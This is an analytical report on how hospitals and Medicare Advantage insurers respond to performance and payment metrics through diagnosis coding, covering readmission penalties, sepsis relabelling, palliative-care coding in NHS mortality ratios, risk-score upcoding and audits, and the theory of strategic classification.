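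Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues examined 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014. Recorded secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals in the programme and by 20% at control hospitals, according to *Hospital readmission reduction*, a 2018 University of Michigan press release about the study. The researchers attributed 63% of the apparent fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses.

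The researchers were careful not to call this gaming, although it looks like gaming on a huge scale. One of them, Andrew Ryan, pointed out that hospitals might have recorded too little illness before the programme instead of too much afterwards. Another problem is that the controls were critical access hospitals, which Gupta describes as very different from the hospitals in the programme. Medicare reimburses critical access hospitals for their costs but pays other hospitals more for sicker patients, so the hospitals in the programme had a reason to record more illness even if nobody had been counting readmissions.

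Ody and colleagues traced much of the change to a new electronic form for Medicare claims. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, CMS began encouraging hospitals to use a version with room for 25. Hospitals had been running out of space on the old form, and they used the extra space to list more diagnoses. The share of admissions in the study with nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed.

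To see how much this mattered, the researchers calculated the risk-adjusted readmission rate twice, once with every diagnosis and once with only the first nine on each claim. The yearly changes, in percentage points, were:

| | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme became law (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Between the law and the first penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
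| After penalties began (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |

The faster decline after the law passed was 48% smaller when only nine diagnoses were used. The last row of the table shows that once hospitals faced real penalties, the rate based on all diagnoses fell more slowly than the rate based on nine. It would have been expected to keep falling faster if hospitals had still been padding their longer lists. This comparison would miss any exaggeration within the first nine diagnoses.

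*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined the same change to the form in 48 million hospital stays. On 1 January 2011, the number of distinct types of illness on patients' records jumped by 17.7% for the conditions in the readmissions programme and 17.9% for all others. If hospitals had been gaming the programme, the jump should have been larger for the conditions it covered.

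The extra diagnoses also contained some real information. Given one patient who returned to hospital and one who did not, Sukul and colleagues' model gave the first a higher risk 64.7% of the time before the change and 65.1% afterwards. The improvement was tiny, but invented illnesses would have made the predictions worse.

Larger hospitals had bigger increases than small ones, perhaps because more of their patients had long lists of illnesses that the old form cut short. This difference may explain part of the gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found, since critical access hospitals are small. It also means the effects on penalties may not have cancelled out completely, so the change in the form could have moved money from one hospital to another without anyone intending it.

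Gaming may still have played some part. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, Sukul and colleagues found that recorded illness rose for conditions in the readmissions programme and fell very slightly for others. This is consistent with hospitals using the new software to record more illness where it helped their scores. However, another measure of severity, which determines what Medicare pays for a stay, fell for the same conditions, and hospitals trying to make their patients look sicker would probably not have wanted that.

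A regulator who sees recorded illness jump should therefore check whether the forms, software or coding rules have changed before accusing anyone. Repeating the calculation with the old limit, as Ody and colleagues did, is an easy way to distinguish a change in the records from a change in the patients.

### What was left after the correction

Even with only nine diagnoses counted, readmissions fell between the law's passage and the first penalties by 1.35 percentage points more than expected from the earlier trend. Ody and colleagues doubt that the programme caused this, because the hospitals and conditions it covered had higher readmission rates to begin with. If all rates drop by a tenth, a group that starts at 20% falls by 2 points and a group that starts at 15% falls by 1.5, so the first group seems to have improved more even though nothing affected it in particular. When the researchers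 compared percentage changes instead, the difference between the covered and uncovered groups disappeared.

They conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as people had thought. One author told reporters that no effect was more likely, because critical access hospitals had no reason to respond to penalties they could not receive. Ibrahim also thought the effect was at best about half the original estimate, according to Advisory Board (2019).

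On the other side, MedPAC reports that raw readmission rates, which coding can't lower, fell faster for the conditions in the programme than for others. But different starting points still affect comparisons of raw rates, and a hospital can lower its raw rate by not admitting people who come back.

### Better treatment or fewer admissions

A patient who returns with breathing trouble may spend the night in a hospital bed "under observation". Medicare treats this as outpatient care, so the return doesn't change the hospital's readmission score. This is selection, because the hospital is choosing which returns to count. It may also be good medicine, since some patients who return need only a few hours of treatment.

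Gupta tried to separate better treatment from selective admission by comparing hospitals that faced larger and smaller expected penalties. Gupta examined whether hospitals followed recommended treatments more often, such as giving aspirin to heart-attack patients, and how they handled patients who returned within 30 days. In the final article, published in 2021, Gupta attributes about half of the reduction in readmissions to better treatment and the rest to hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Deaths among heart-attack patients also fell.

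These results are more favourable to the programme than those of Ody and colleagues, though the studies use different comparisons. If Gupta is right, the penalties improved care, but the readmission rate overstates the improvement about twofold.

The rules may weaken a hospital's incentive to care well for a patient who is doing badly. A second return by the same patient within the 30 days adds no penalty, and a patient who dies at home without coming back never counts as a readmission. A hospital could therefore improve its readmission score by turning away people who needed a bed, even as more of its patients died.

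Researchers disagree about whether this happened. In JAMA in 2018, Wadhera and colleagues reported that after the government announced the programme, deaths in the month after discharge rose more than the earlier trend predicted among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among heart attack patients. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, another analysis of Medicare records, also found that more pneumonia patients were dying after discharge. But their death rate had already been rising by 0.005 percentage points a month before the programme, and the trend did not change significantly after the announcement or the first penalties. Fewer pneumonia patients died in hospital over the same years, so some deaths may have happened after discharge instead.

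The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how fast deaths would have risen without the programme. Changes in coding make it harder still, because if hospitals record more illness, a risk model predicts more deaths, and a real increase in mortality looks smaller after adjustment. Neither the claim that the programme killed people nor the claim that it was harmless has been proven.

### Recording pneumonia as sepsis

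Medicare also scores hospitals on how many patients die within 30 days, and these scores affect payment through a separate programme. For years the pneumonia score covered only patients with pneumonia as their principal diagnosis. A patient whose pneumonia has caused organ failure may also have respiratory failure or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital could accurately list either pneumonia or one of these conditions first, but the patient counted towards the pneumonia score only if pneumonia came first.

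MDedge reports that Michael Rothberg and colleagues found hospitals increasingly doing this with their sickest pneumonia patients. The change made pneumonia treatment appear to have improved more than it had. It may not have been deliberate, since doctors may also have become better at recognising sepsis.

Sjoding, Iwashyna and colleagues (2015) simulated what a hospital could gain, in *Gaming Hospital-Level Pneumonia 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Measures*. Using Medicare data from 2009, they looked for pneumonia patients whose records also mentioned respiratory failure or another failing organ, and gave them a principal diagnosis of sepsis or respiratory failure. They did this for samples of 100 hospitals whose rates were worse than the median:

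| | Hospitals that improved | Average improvement | Hospitals that became better than the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 90 of 100 | 1.09 percentage points | 41 |
| Pneumonia readmissions | 66 of 100 | 0.34 percentage points | 15 |

The larger effect on deaths makes sense, because organ failure predicts death more strongly than it predicts readmission. Some patients also die before discharge, so the readmission score never includes them.

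As with the transplant centres that turned down risky patients, removing a case improves a hospital's score only if the patient's true risk is higher than the model's estimate. Medicare's models make this likely because they leave out many diagnoses from the current stay, partly so that a hospital can't pass off its own complications as illnesses the patient already had. As a result, they may not account for a pneumonia patient's failing organs, which gives the hospital more to gain from removing the case.

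In October 2015, CMS widened its definition of pneumonia for the readmissions programme to include some patients with sepsis and some with aspiration pneumonia, which people develop after inhaling food or fluid. *Changes in coding of pneumonia* (2019) reports that the old definition covered about 2.3 million hospital stays between 2008 and 2015, and that the new one would have covered about 3.6 million.

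### Sepsis and private insurers in the 2026 rules

CMS is now adding sepsis to the readmissions programme as a separate condition. Under the rule it issued in July 2026, hospitals will get two years of confidential results, and sepsis will affect payments from October 2029. The agency had planned to start a year earlier but postponed this after hospitals objected, HFMA reports. The first penalties will cover patients discharged from July 2026 onwards, so the records hospitals are making now will affect them.

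Once sepsis has its own score, relabelling a pneumonia patient as septic will no longer remove that patient from the programme. Relabelling the patient as having respiratory failure seems likely to still work, because that condition is not on the list. Until now, hospitals gained by diagnosing sepsis in their sickest pneumonia patients. Under the new score, they may also have a reason to diagnose it in mildly ill people who are unlikely to return, since this could improve their score if the model overestimates those patients' risk. Some hospitals told CMS that sepsis is too loosely defined for a fair comparison. CMS replied that the measure had been rigorously tested and did not need a single agreed definition.

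Since the payment year that began in October 2026, the readmission scores have included patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans, and have covered two years of data instead of three, as BDO's *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS* explains. More than half of Medicare's enrollees are in these plans, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), so leaving them out had made the scores less and less representative. The penalties still apply only to payments from Traditional Medicare.

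Including these patients makes the scores more complete but brings in records from insurers that earn more by reporting more illness. If an insurer reports diagnoses aggressively, the model may predict more readmissions at the hospitals its members use, and those hospitals would look better without having done anything. Researchers will have a clearer idea of how large this effect is, and whether CMS's adjustments remove it, once they have a few years of data.

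### Palliative care in English mortality ratios

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had a similar problem with mortality scores. A private company, Dr Foster, published the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR), which is the ratio of observed to expected deaths multiplied by 100. The model adjusted for whether a patient was receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering and is often given to people who are dying.

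Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths against 90 expected, for an HSMR of 111. Staff then record palliative care for 12 patients, which raises each patient's predicted risk of death from 20% to 95%. Expected deaths rise by 9, to 99, and the HSMR falls to 101.

The best-known dispute concerned Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose failings led to a public inquiry. Medical Xpress (2011) credits the HSMR with identifying the trust as failing in March 2009. Yet *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that Dr Foster's own hospital guide for 2009 ranked the trust ninth safest in England while the regulator was calling it "appalling".

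Brian Jarman, an expert on hospital death rates, told the inquiry that the number of patients recorded as receiving palliative care rose sharply at three trusts in the region between the first and third quarters of 2008. HSJ, a magazine for NHS managers, reports that the share reached about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at the George Eliot trust and 78% at Walsall. Jarman said such changes would have made sense only if the trusts had "suddenly become terminal care hospitals overnight", and described a concerted effort to remove deaths from their record.

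The sudden rise is strong evidence that the three trusts changed how they recorded palliative care, but weaker evidence of intent to game the scores, because they could have been recording too little of it before. Even accurate palliative-care codes are a poor basis for risk adjustment. If a hospital's mistake leaves a patient dying and staff then provide palliative care, the model will count the death as one that was always likely.

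Mortality ratios could also fall as hospitals recorded more diagnoses of every kind. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* describes a chart in which hospitals that listed 2.5 diagnoses per patient had HSMRs 15 to 20 points higher than those that listed about six, though individual hospitals varied widely. Jarman and Dr Foster did not think the number of diagnoses had a significant effect. But another company's risk-adjusted index fell by half in five years while the number of deaths in English hospitals did not fall. Some of the improvement could be real, since hospitals may have treated more patients or older ones during that time, but it is hard to believe that they halved the risk of death.

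The government's own indicator, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), avoids some of these weaknesses. It includes deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so a hospital can't improve its figure by sending dying patients home. It also makes no adjustment for palliative care because, as NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains, trusts still vary considerably in how they record it. The percentage of patients with a palliative-care code appears alongside the indicator, so readers can make their own allowance for it.

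The HSMR's producer, now called Telstra Health, has since come to the same view. Its revised ratio, HSMR+, adds a measure of frailty and leaves out palliative care "to address potential inconsistencies and biases" (Telstra Health, 2024). In the company's tests, removing palliative care made the predictions less accurate for every group of diagnoses, according to its slides for a hospital trust. Telstra Health UK says in an article it sponsored that nearly a third of trusts moved to a different performance band in 2022–23 under the revised method, though other parts of the model had changed too. A trust that cares for an unusually large number of dying people may now look worse than it deserves, but trusts can no longer improve their ratios by coding more patients as palliative.

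## Payments set by predicted cost: Medicare Advantage and hospital billing

A hospital with too many readmissions loses at most 3% of its base Medicare payments. A private insurer in Medicare Advantage has more at stake, because Medicare multiplies its whole payment for each member by a score that rises with the member's recorded illnesses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will pay these insurers $615 billion in 2026.

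### What one diagnosis is worth

The payment for each member is a base rate multiplied by a risk score. The base rate depends on the insurer's bid for covering an average patient and on a ceiling that Medicare sets for each county. The risk score compares the member's predicted cost with that of the average person in Traditional Medicare, who scores 1.0. CMS computes the score from age, sex, a few other facts such as disability, and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. CMS groups diagnoses into categories with similar costs. If a member's records show several stages of the same disease, only the most severe stage counts.

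In the current model, a woman aged 65 to 69 who lives at home and does not have Medicaid starts with 0.330. A diagnosis of hypertensive heart disease with heart failure adds 0.360, according to a coding guide from Banner Health Network. Two adjustments follow, set out in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). CMS divides the score by 1.079, which keeps the average in Traditional Medicare at 1.0 as recorded illness drifts upwards. It then takes off 5.9% because private insurers record more diagnoses. With the average cost in Traditional Medicare, $1,297.74 a month, as the base rate, the payments for 2027 are:

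| | Without heart failure | With heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coefficients | 0.330 | 0.690 |
| Score after both adjustments | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| Payment for the year | $4,482 | $9,371 |

The heart failure diagnosis alone adds about $4,900 to the insurer's payment, more than doubling it. The exact amount varies with the county and the insurer's bid. MedPAC puts the average addition for the 20 most common diagnosis categories at about $3,400 a year. The extra money covers the care the woman is likely to need if she has heart failure, but the insurer receives it even if she doesn't have the condition and doesn't need that care.

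### How Geruso and Layton separated coding from health

Upcoding means recording more, or more severe, diagnoses than a patient's condition warrants. Comparing the scores of private plan members with those of people in Traditional Medicare does not reveal it, because the private plan members could have higher scores from being sicker. To avoid this problem, Geruso and Layton, in their 2020 article "Upcoding", tracked the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether in private plans or Traditional Medicare, as the share in private plans changed.

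People who switch to a private plan still count toward the county's average risk score, whether they are healthy or sick. If private plans and traditional Medicare recorded illness in the same way, switching would not change the average. If private insurers inflate scores, the average rises as more people switch, which makes the inflation detectable. For example, if everyone has a true score of 1.0 and private insurers inflate it by 10%, the average is 1.02 when a fifth of the county is in private plans and 1.03 when three tenths are.

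The method would give a wrong estimate if a county's residents became sicker just as private plans expanded there. Geruso and Layton could check for this because diagnoses affect the score a year later. A new member's first score is based on diagnoses from Traditional Medicare, so inflation should appear only in the following year. It did, and the part of the score based on age and sex, which insurers can't influence, did not rise.

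The inflation they found ranged from 6% to 16%, depending on the type of plan. Scores were highest in plans closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned plans, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015). That makes sense because doctors record the diagnoses, and an independent doctor gains little from an insurer's higher score.

MedPAC describes more recent evidence from a working paper by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined primary care companies. The risk scores of a doctor's Medicare Advantage patients had risen by 25% two years after the doctor joined, and by 35% after five years. The patients did not use more care, though they probably would have if they had become that much sicker, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

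### Why accurate diagnoses can still cause overpayment

MedPAC uses the term "coding intensity" for all the extra diagnoses that private insurers record, whether or not they are accurate. Medicare overpays even for the accurate ones because its payment model is based on records from Traditional Medicare. Those records list fewer diagnoses, since doctors in Traditional Medicare are paid mostly for procedures.

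In a hypothetical group of 100 people in Traditional Medicare, 20 have diabetes, which costs $3,000 a year to treat, but doctors record it for only 10 of them. The model spreads the other 10's $30,000 in diabetes costs over the 90 people without a recorded diagnosis, at $333 each. This $333 is included in everyone's predicted cost, and a recorded diabetes diagnosis adds the remaining $2,667.

If a private insurer covers the same 100 people and correctly records all 20 cases of diabetes, Medicare pays it $333 for each person and $2,667 for each case. That comes to about $86,700 for diabetes that costs $60,000 to treat. Medicare has paid for some of the diabetes twice, even though the insurer recorded nothing false.

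### MedPAC's estimate of the excess

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay private insurers 14% more in 2026 than their members would have cost in Traditional Medicare, an excess of $76 billion. It reaches this figure in three steps:

1. It compares payments to insurers with spending in Traditional Medicare on people who have the same risk scores and live in the same counties. On this comparison, the insurers cost about $3 billion less.
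2. It estimates how much healthier private members are than their scores suggest. It looks at people who switched from Traditional Medicare and compares their spending before the switch with what their scores predicted, then estimates how the gap changes over time. This adds $57 billion.
3. It compares scores between the two programmes for people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and residence in an institution or at home. It attributes any remaining difference to coding. In 2026 private members' scores are about 10% too high, and about 4% too high after CMS's 5.9% reduction. This adds $22 billion.

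Three quarters of the excess therefore comes from what MedPAC calls favourable selection, not from coding. Much of this may not be gaming, because people who rarely see a doctor may mind a private plan's restrictions less. But insurers may also design benefits that deter expensive patients, and MedPAC can't say how much each explanation contributes.

The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry coalition, rejects the estimate. It says that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's figure for 2024 although the programme had not changed, and that MedPAC exaggerates coding and leaves out most beneficiaries. An industry statement quoted in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* adds that MedPAC ignores the programme's superior value. According to the same report, CMS leaders had published different estimates of coding.

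The complaint about missing beneficiaries is partly valid, because MedPAC measures selection only in people who switched to a private plan and has to extend the result to those who chose one as soon as they became eligible for Medicare. However, it cites two recent studies that found even stronger selection among these people. The complaint about value doesn't address MedPAC's question, which is whether Medicare pays more for the same people. Private plans may well offer benefits worth having even if it does. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center describe the insurers' objections as an advocacy campaign to discredit the findings.

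MedPAC also supports its total with evidence from insurers' own bids. If selection and coding made no difference, the bids would imply that insurers treat patients for 28% less than Traditional Medicare does. MedPAC's corrections reduce that saving to 18%, which is much easier to believe because studies of what insurers save on care find 12% to 16%.

The precise numbers are less certain. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an excess of 20% for 2025, which it has since lowered to 17%. In its coding estimate, MedPAC also assumes that people who match on a few basic facts are equally ill on average. Oseran and colleagues avoided that assumption by using laboratory results and medical records. They found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in Traditional Medicare, but chronic kidney disease and obesity were not. Yet in the data that determine payment, Kronick and colleagues found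 that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

### Chart reviews and health assessments

Insurers have several ways to find diagnoses that doctors did not report. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or contractors read a patient's medical records and add diagnoses missing from the doctor's claims. In a health risk assessment, the patient answers questions about their health at a yearly check-up or during a home visit that the insurer arranges.

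MedPAC counted the diagnoses that appeared in 2022 only through one of these channels, with no sign that a doctor or hospital had treated the patient for them that year:

| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one such diagnosis | 5.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Diagnosis categories with no other source | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Payments in 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

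MedPAC estimates that the two channels together accounted for about $34 billion, or half of all coding intensity, in 2023. That is less than the sum of the two separate figures, presumably because the channels overlap. Only about a fifth of the payments from assessments come from home visits, which attract much of the criticism, and the rest come from yearly check-ups.

When a patient has a serious diagnosis on record but no treatment for it, either the patient has the disease and should probably be getting treatment, or Medicare is paying for a disease the patient doesn't have. Assessments can improve care when a doctor follows up on them, so MedPAC wants insurers to keep using them, but it would not let a diagnosis raise payments if it appears only in an assessment.

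Chart reviews could also correct mistakes, since a reviewer can find reported illnesses that the patient does not have just as easily as unreported ones. Several lawsuits allege that insurers looked for missing diagnoses to add and left false ones in place. If so, the reviews would raise payments even if insurers' original records contained as many false diagnoses as missing ones.

Insurers also pay doctors to confirm suspected diagnoses. They send a form listing illnesses that a patient may have, sometimes inferred from prescriptions, and pay for the completed form or for each diagnosis submitted. A fee for each confirmed diagnosis gives the doctor an incentive to confirm it, even when the insurer has a sensible reason to ask, such as an insulin prescription that suggests diabetes.

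### A flat reduction and a revised model

Since 2010, CMS has reduced every Medicare Advantage member's risk score by a fixed percentage to offset extra coding. The reduction began at 3.41% and has been 5.9% since 2018. That is the minimum the law allows, and CMS has never exceeded it. MedPAC calculates that offsetting the full effect of extra coding in 2026 would require a 9.3% reduction.

Coding differs widely between insurers. In 2024, about half of the insurers, with 16% of members, coded so little that the reduction left them worse off. Eight insurers gave their members risk scores more than 20% higher than those of comparable people in Traditional Medicare.

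Insurers that code more can also attract more members. MedPAC gives an example of two plans with the same patients and the same costs. One has an average score of 0.97 and can offer $15 a month in extra benefits, while the other has raised its average to 1.03 by coding more and can offer $52. A third plan, which scores 0.97 but has the highest quality rating, can offer $49. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said this "creates irresistible incentives to play the game," according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts Curb Costs*.

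A revised risk model, V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026, has done more. It removed some conditions that private insurers recorded far more often than Traditional Medicare did, such as angina, a kind of chest pain. It also gave the same weight to diabetes with and without complications. Insurers had been recording uncomplicated diabetes less often than Traditional Medicare and complicated diabetes far more often, so equal weights removed the reward for choosing the more serious code. The drawback is that insurers no longer get more for patients whose diabetes really is worse.

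MedPAC estimates that in 2024, the scores of private plan members would have been 18% too high under the old model and 9% too high under V28. CMS was still blending the two models that year, so the actual figure was 14%, down from 17% in 2023. MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. Scores mostly fell furthest at the organisations that coded most heavily. Scores that were more than 25% above Traditional Medicare under the old model fell by 23 percentage points on average, while those slightly below Traditional Medicare fell by less than 2.

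The improvement may not last. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections that do not explicitly allow for insurers adapting to V28. When CMS introduced an earlier revision in 2014, coding grew faster as insurers learned which diagnoses still raised their payments. Some insurers blamed V28 when they cut back their plans, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*. But the money available for extra benefits reached a record $222 a month per member in 2026, so insurers can still compete under V28.

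### Audits and the Humana case

The patient's medical record must support every diagnosis that raises a payment. CMS audits insurers to check this, but for years the audits posed little threat to them. Audits of the 2007 data covered 37 contracts and recovered $13.7 million, and CMS did not audit the next three years. MedPAC estimates that coding intensity added $184 billion to payments between 2007 and 2024.

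The audits recovered so little partly because CMS reclaimed money only for the patients it had checked. Suppose it checks 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and finds overpayments averaging $500 per member. It would recover $100,000 from those 200, but $25 million if it applied the average to all 50,000. In 2023, CMS issued a rule that allowed this kind of extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards.

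The insurer Humana sued, objecting that CMS had dropped an allowance, promised in 2012, for errors in Traditional Medicare's records. The argument is reasonable up to a point. If some diabetes diagnoses in Traditional Medicare are false, those patients cost less than patients who have diabetes, and the model sets the payment for diabetes too low. An insurer that had to repay the money it received for every unsupported diagnosis would then be underpaid for the genuine ones. But the allowance matters only if the errors are common enough to distort payments noticeably.

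In September 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule without settling that question. The judge ruled that CMS had changed its reasons between the draft and the final version without giving insurers a proper chance to respond. CMS filed a notice of appeal. It has said that it will audit every contract, and it has selected 355 for the 2019 payment year. It remains uncertain whether CMS can extrapolate from the results.

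The health department's inspector general audited diagnoses of types that were likely to be wrong and found no support for 70% of them. Diagnoses of acute stroke that appeared on one doctor's record without a matching hospital record were wrong 96% of the time. Most of these patients had probably had a stroke in the past, which does not raise the payment. The error rate for all diagnoses must be much lower, because the audit covered only diagnoses that looked suspicious.

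However, audits can't recover the whole cost of extra coding, because an accurate diagnosis that a doctor in Traditional Medicare would have left out passes an audit and still raises the payment.

### The 2026 rule on chart reviews

In April 2026, CMS decided that, from 2027, diagnoses found by chart review won't affect the score if they are in "unlinked" records, which CMS (2026) describes as diagnosis information not tied to a specific encounter with a patient. Insurers may still submit these diagnoses. The rule has an exception for people who switch insurers, whose new insurer has no record of their earlier visits.

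The rule does not cover chart reviews that the insurer links to a visit. An insurer could therefore keep some of the money by matching its findings to visits, which may be easy when the diagnosis came from a doctor's notes. For this reason, the $24 billion that MedPAC attributes to chart reviews is not a forecast of the rule's savings.

CMS also dropped a larger change, a proposal to refit the risk model to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. It kept the existing version, which uses data from 2018 and 2019. KFF reports that the industry had lobbied hard against the update, including through a campaign that sent CMS thousands of identical letters. According to the American Hospital Association's notice *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage rates CY 2027* (2026), payments will rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion. In January, CMS had expected a rise of 0.09%. Newer data on medical costs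 account for part of the difference, so it can't all be attributed to lobbying.

### Hospital bills

Hospitals also earn more by recording more illness. Medicare pays a fixed price for each stay, based on the main diagnosis and treatment. For many types of stay, the price is higher if the patient has a complication and highest if the complication is major. One extra diagnosis can raise a stay to the highest price.

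Daniel Crespin and colleagues studied these groups in five states in a 2024 Health Affairs article. Between 2011 and 2019, discharges in the highest-intensity groups rose by 41%. They estimated that changes in the patients, their length of stay and the hospitals would have produced a rise of only 13%. They attributed the rest, about two thirds of the growth, to upcoding, and linked it to $14.6 billion in payments from all insurers in 2019.

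The two thirds is best read as an upper limit, because it includes everything the researchers could not otherwise explain. American hospitals switched to a much more detailed set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, and better records would look the same as exaggerated ones in this calculation. Recorded illness can rise sharply without any intent to game, as with the longer claim form of 2011.

Gautam Gowrisankaran, Keith Joiner and Jianjing Lin had tried to distinguish the two explanations in a 2016 working paper. Hospitals may leave out some complications because finding and listing them all isn't worth the effort. In 2007, Medicare changed its payment groups, which altered both the reward for recording complications and the work involved. If hospitals used electronic records to inflate bills, recorded severity should have risen most where the reward was largest. The researchers found no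 significant sign of this. At hospitals with electronic records, severity rose for medical patients relative to surgical ones, which the researchers attributed to the records making medical cases easier to code fully.

This shows that a payer's costs can rise because honest record-keeping has become easier. It does not refute Crespin and colleagues, who studied later years, when hospitals had more experience with both the software and the payment groups.

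### AI for finding diagnoses and choosing audits

AI can lower the cost of coding further. MedPAC, drawing on industry material from 2020, reports that some insurers and their contractors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. A new diagnosis brings in $3,400 on average, so reviewing charts at $34 each breaks even if one chart in a hundred yields a new diagnosis. If software cut the cost to $3.40 per chart, one in a thousand would be enough, and insurers could profit from searching the records of almost every member.

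AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations between doctor and patient, could have a similar effect. They might include illnesses that a busy doctor would have left out, or prompt the doctor to add a diagnosis that the conversation barely supports. Either could explain a rise in recorded illness after a clinic adopts a scribe. The rise would be more suspicious if only the diagnoses that raise payments became more common, or if patients with the new diagnoses received no more treatment than before.

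CMS also uses prediction in its audits. For 2018 and 2019 payments, a model estimates how much each member's score would fall if auditors checked the records, and CMS draws its sample from the tenth of each contract's members with the largest expected fall. For 2018, it also samples members whose diagnoses all came from chart reviews. Choosing records this way should uncover more errors per record reviewed. But CMS can't infer how accurate the other records are from the error rate in the most suspicious tenth, so that rate is not a fair basis for reclaiming money across the whole contract.

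CMS uses its AI model to find diagnoses that the medical record does not support, while insurers can use a good AI chart-reading tool to find diagnoses that the record does support. An insurer with better software could therefore make fewer errors, pass more audits and still receive more than its members would have cost in Traditional Medicare.

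## Strategic classification: what theory says about gaming

Strategic classification is the study of rules that people or institutions respond to by weighing the benefit of a better result against the burden of getting it. A transplant centre deciding whether to insert a balloon pump has to weigh a higher place on the list against the burden on the centre and the patient. An insurer deciding whether to search old charts for diagnoses faces the same kind of choice. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Its opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

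### The basic model

A regulator first publishes a rule that accepts some records and rejects others. The governed party then decides whether to change its true record, x, into some other record, y. It chooses y to maximise

reward for y − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the manipulation cost of getting from x to y. The regulator wants its decisions to be right about the true records. It knows the costs, so it can work out how the other side will respond to each possible rule before publishing one. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits itself first.

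Suppose applicants have true scores between 0 and 100, and those with at least 60 deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point added to the record subtracts 0.1 from that benefit, so applicants will add up to ten points if that lets them pass (assuming they do so even when they only break even). If the regulator publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a true score of at least 50 will pass, including those below 60 who don't deserve to. If it publishes 70, only applicants with true scores of at least 60 will pass. The accurate threshold is therefore ten points above the standard of 60.

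The higher threshold is accurate only if applicants do game. If they all reported their true scores, a threshold of 70 would reject everyone between 60 and 70, so a regulator who overestimates gaming ends up rejecting honest applicants. Hardt and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was badly estimated, though they had to model the spammers' responses instead of observing them.

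The best rule is easy to find when every record has a price and the cost of a change is the difference between two prices. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs all parents the price of 50 books. An applicant who wants to pass will choose the cheapest record that the rule accepts. Accepting every more expensive record as well doesn't change who gets in, so the regulator only has to choose a minimum price, which it can estimate from a sample of applicants.

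When several inputs each have a fixed cost per unit, this rule weights each input by its cost. An input that costs nothing to change gets no weight, however well it predicts. But the result assumes that applicants can offset the cost of raising one input by lowering another, which is often impossible. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) points out that a student can't freely exchange extracurricular activities for a higher admission-test score. For costs with no such structure, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

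### What accuracy costs the deserving

Under the threshold of 70, an applicant with a true score of 65 has to spend 0.5 to pass, and one with 60 has to spend 1, the whole value of passing. Both deserved to pass from the start. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to deserving applicants the social burden. If the deserving applicants are evenly spread between 60 and 100, the choices look like this:

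| Published threshold | Undeserving applicants who pass | Average cost to a deserving applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those between 50 and 60 | 0 |
| 65 | Those between 55 and 60 | 0.03 |
| 70 | None | 0.125 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. Any rule that is more accurate than the one a regulator would choose if nobody gamed also imposes a larger burden on the deserving. The proof assumes that it always costs more to look like a better prospect. They think regulators should usually settle between the two extremes. The example supports this view, since going from 60 to 65 removes half of the mistakes for about a quarter of the total burden.

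The 2023 amendment on balloon pumps imposes this kind of burden on patients who really need a pump, because most of them must now fail on inotropes first.

Setting a threshold is harder when manipulation costs differ between groups. Suppose each point costs a second group of applicants 0.2, so they can add only five points. A threshold of 70 now rejects the deserving members of this group between 60 and 65. A threshold of 65 classifies this group correctly but accepts undeserving members of the first group. Any threshold in between makes both mistakes. Hu and colleagues show that whenever one group has lower manipulation costs, the regulator's best single rule wrongly accepts some of that group and wrongly rejects some of the other.

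Medicare's flat 5.9% reduction in risk scores has a similar effect, because it is too small for some insurers and too large for others. CMS could in principle set a different reduction for each insurer, whereas Hu and colleagues assume the regulator must treat both groups alike.

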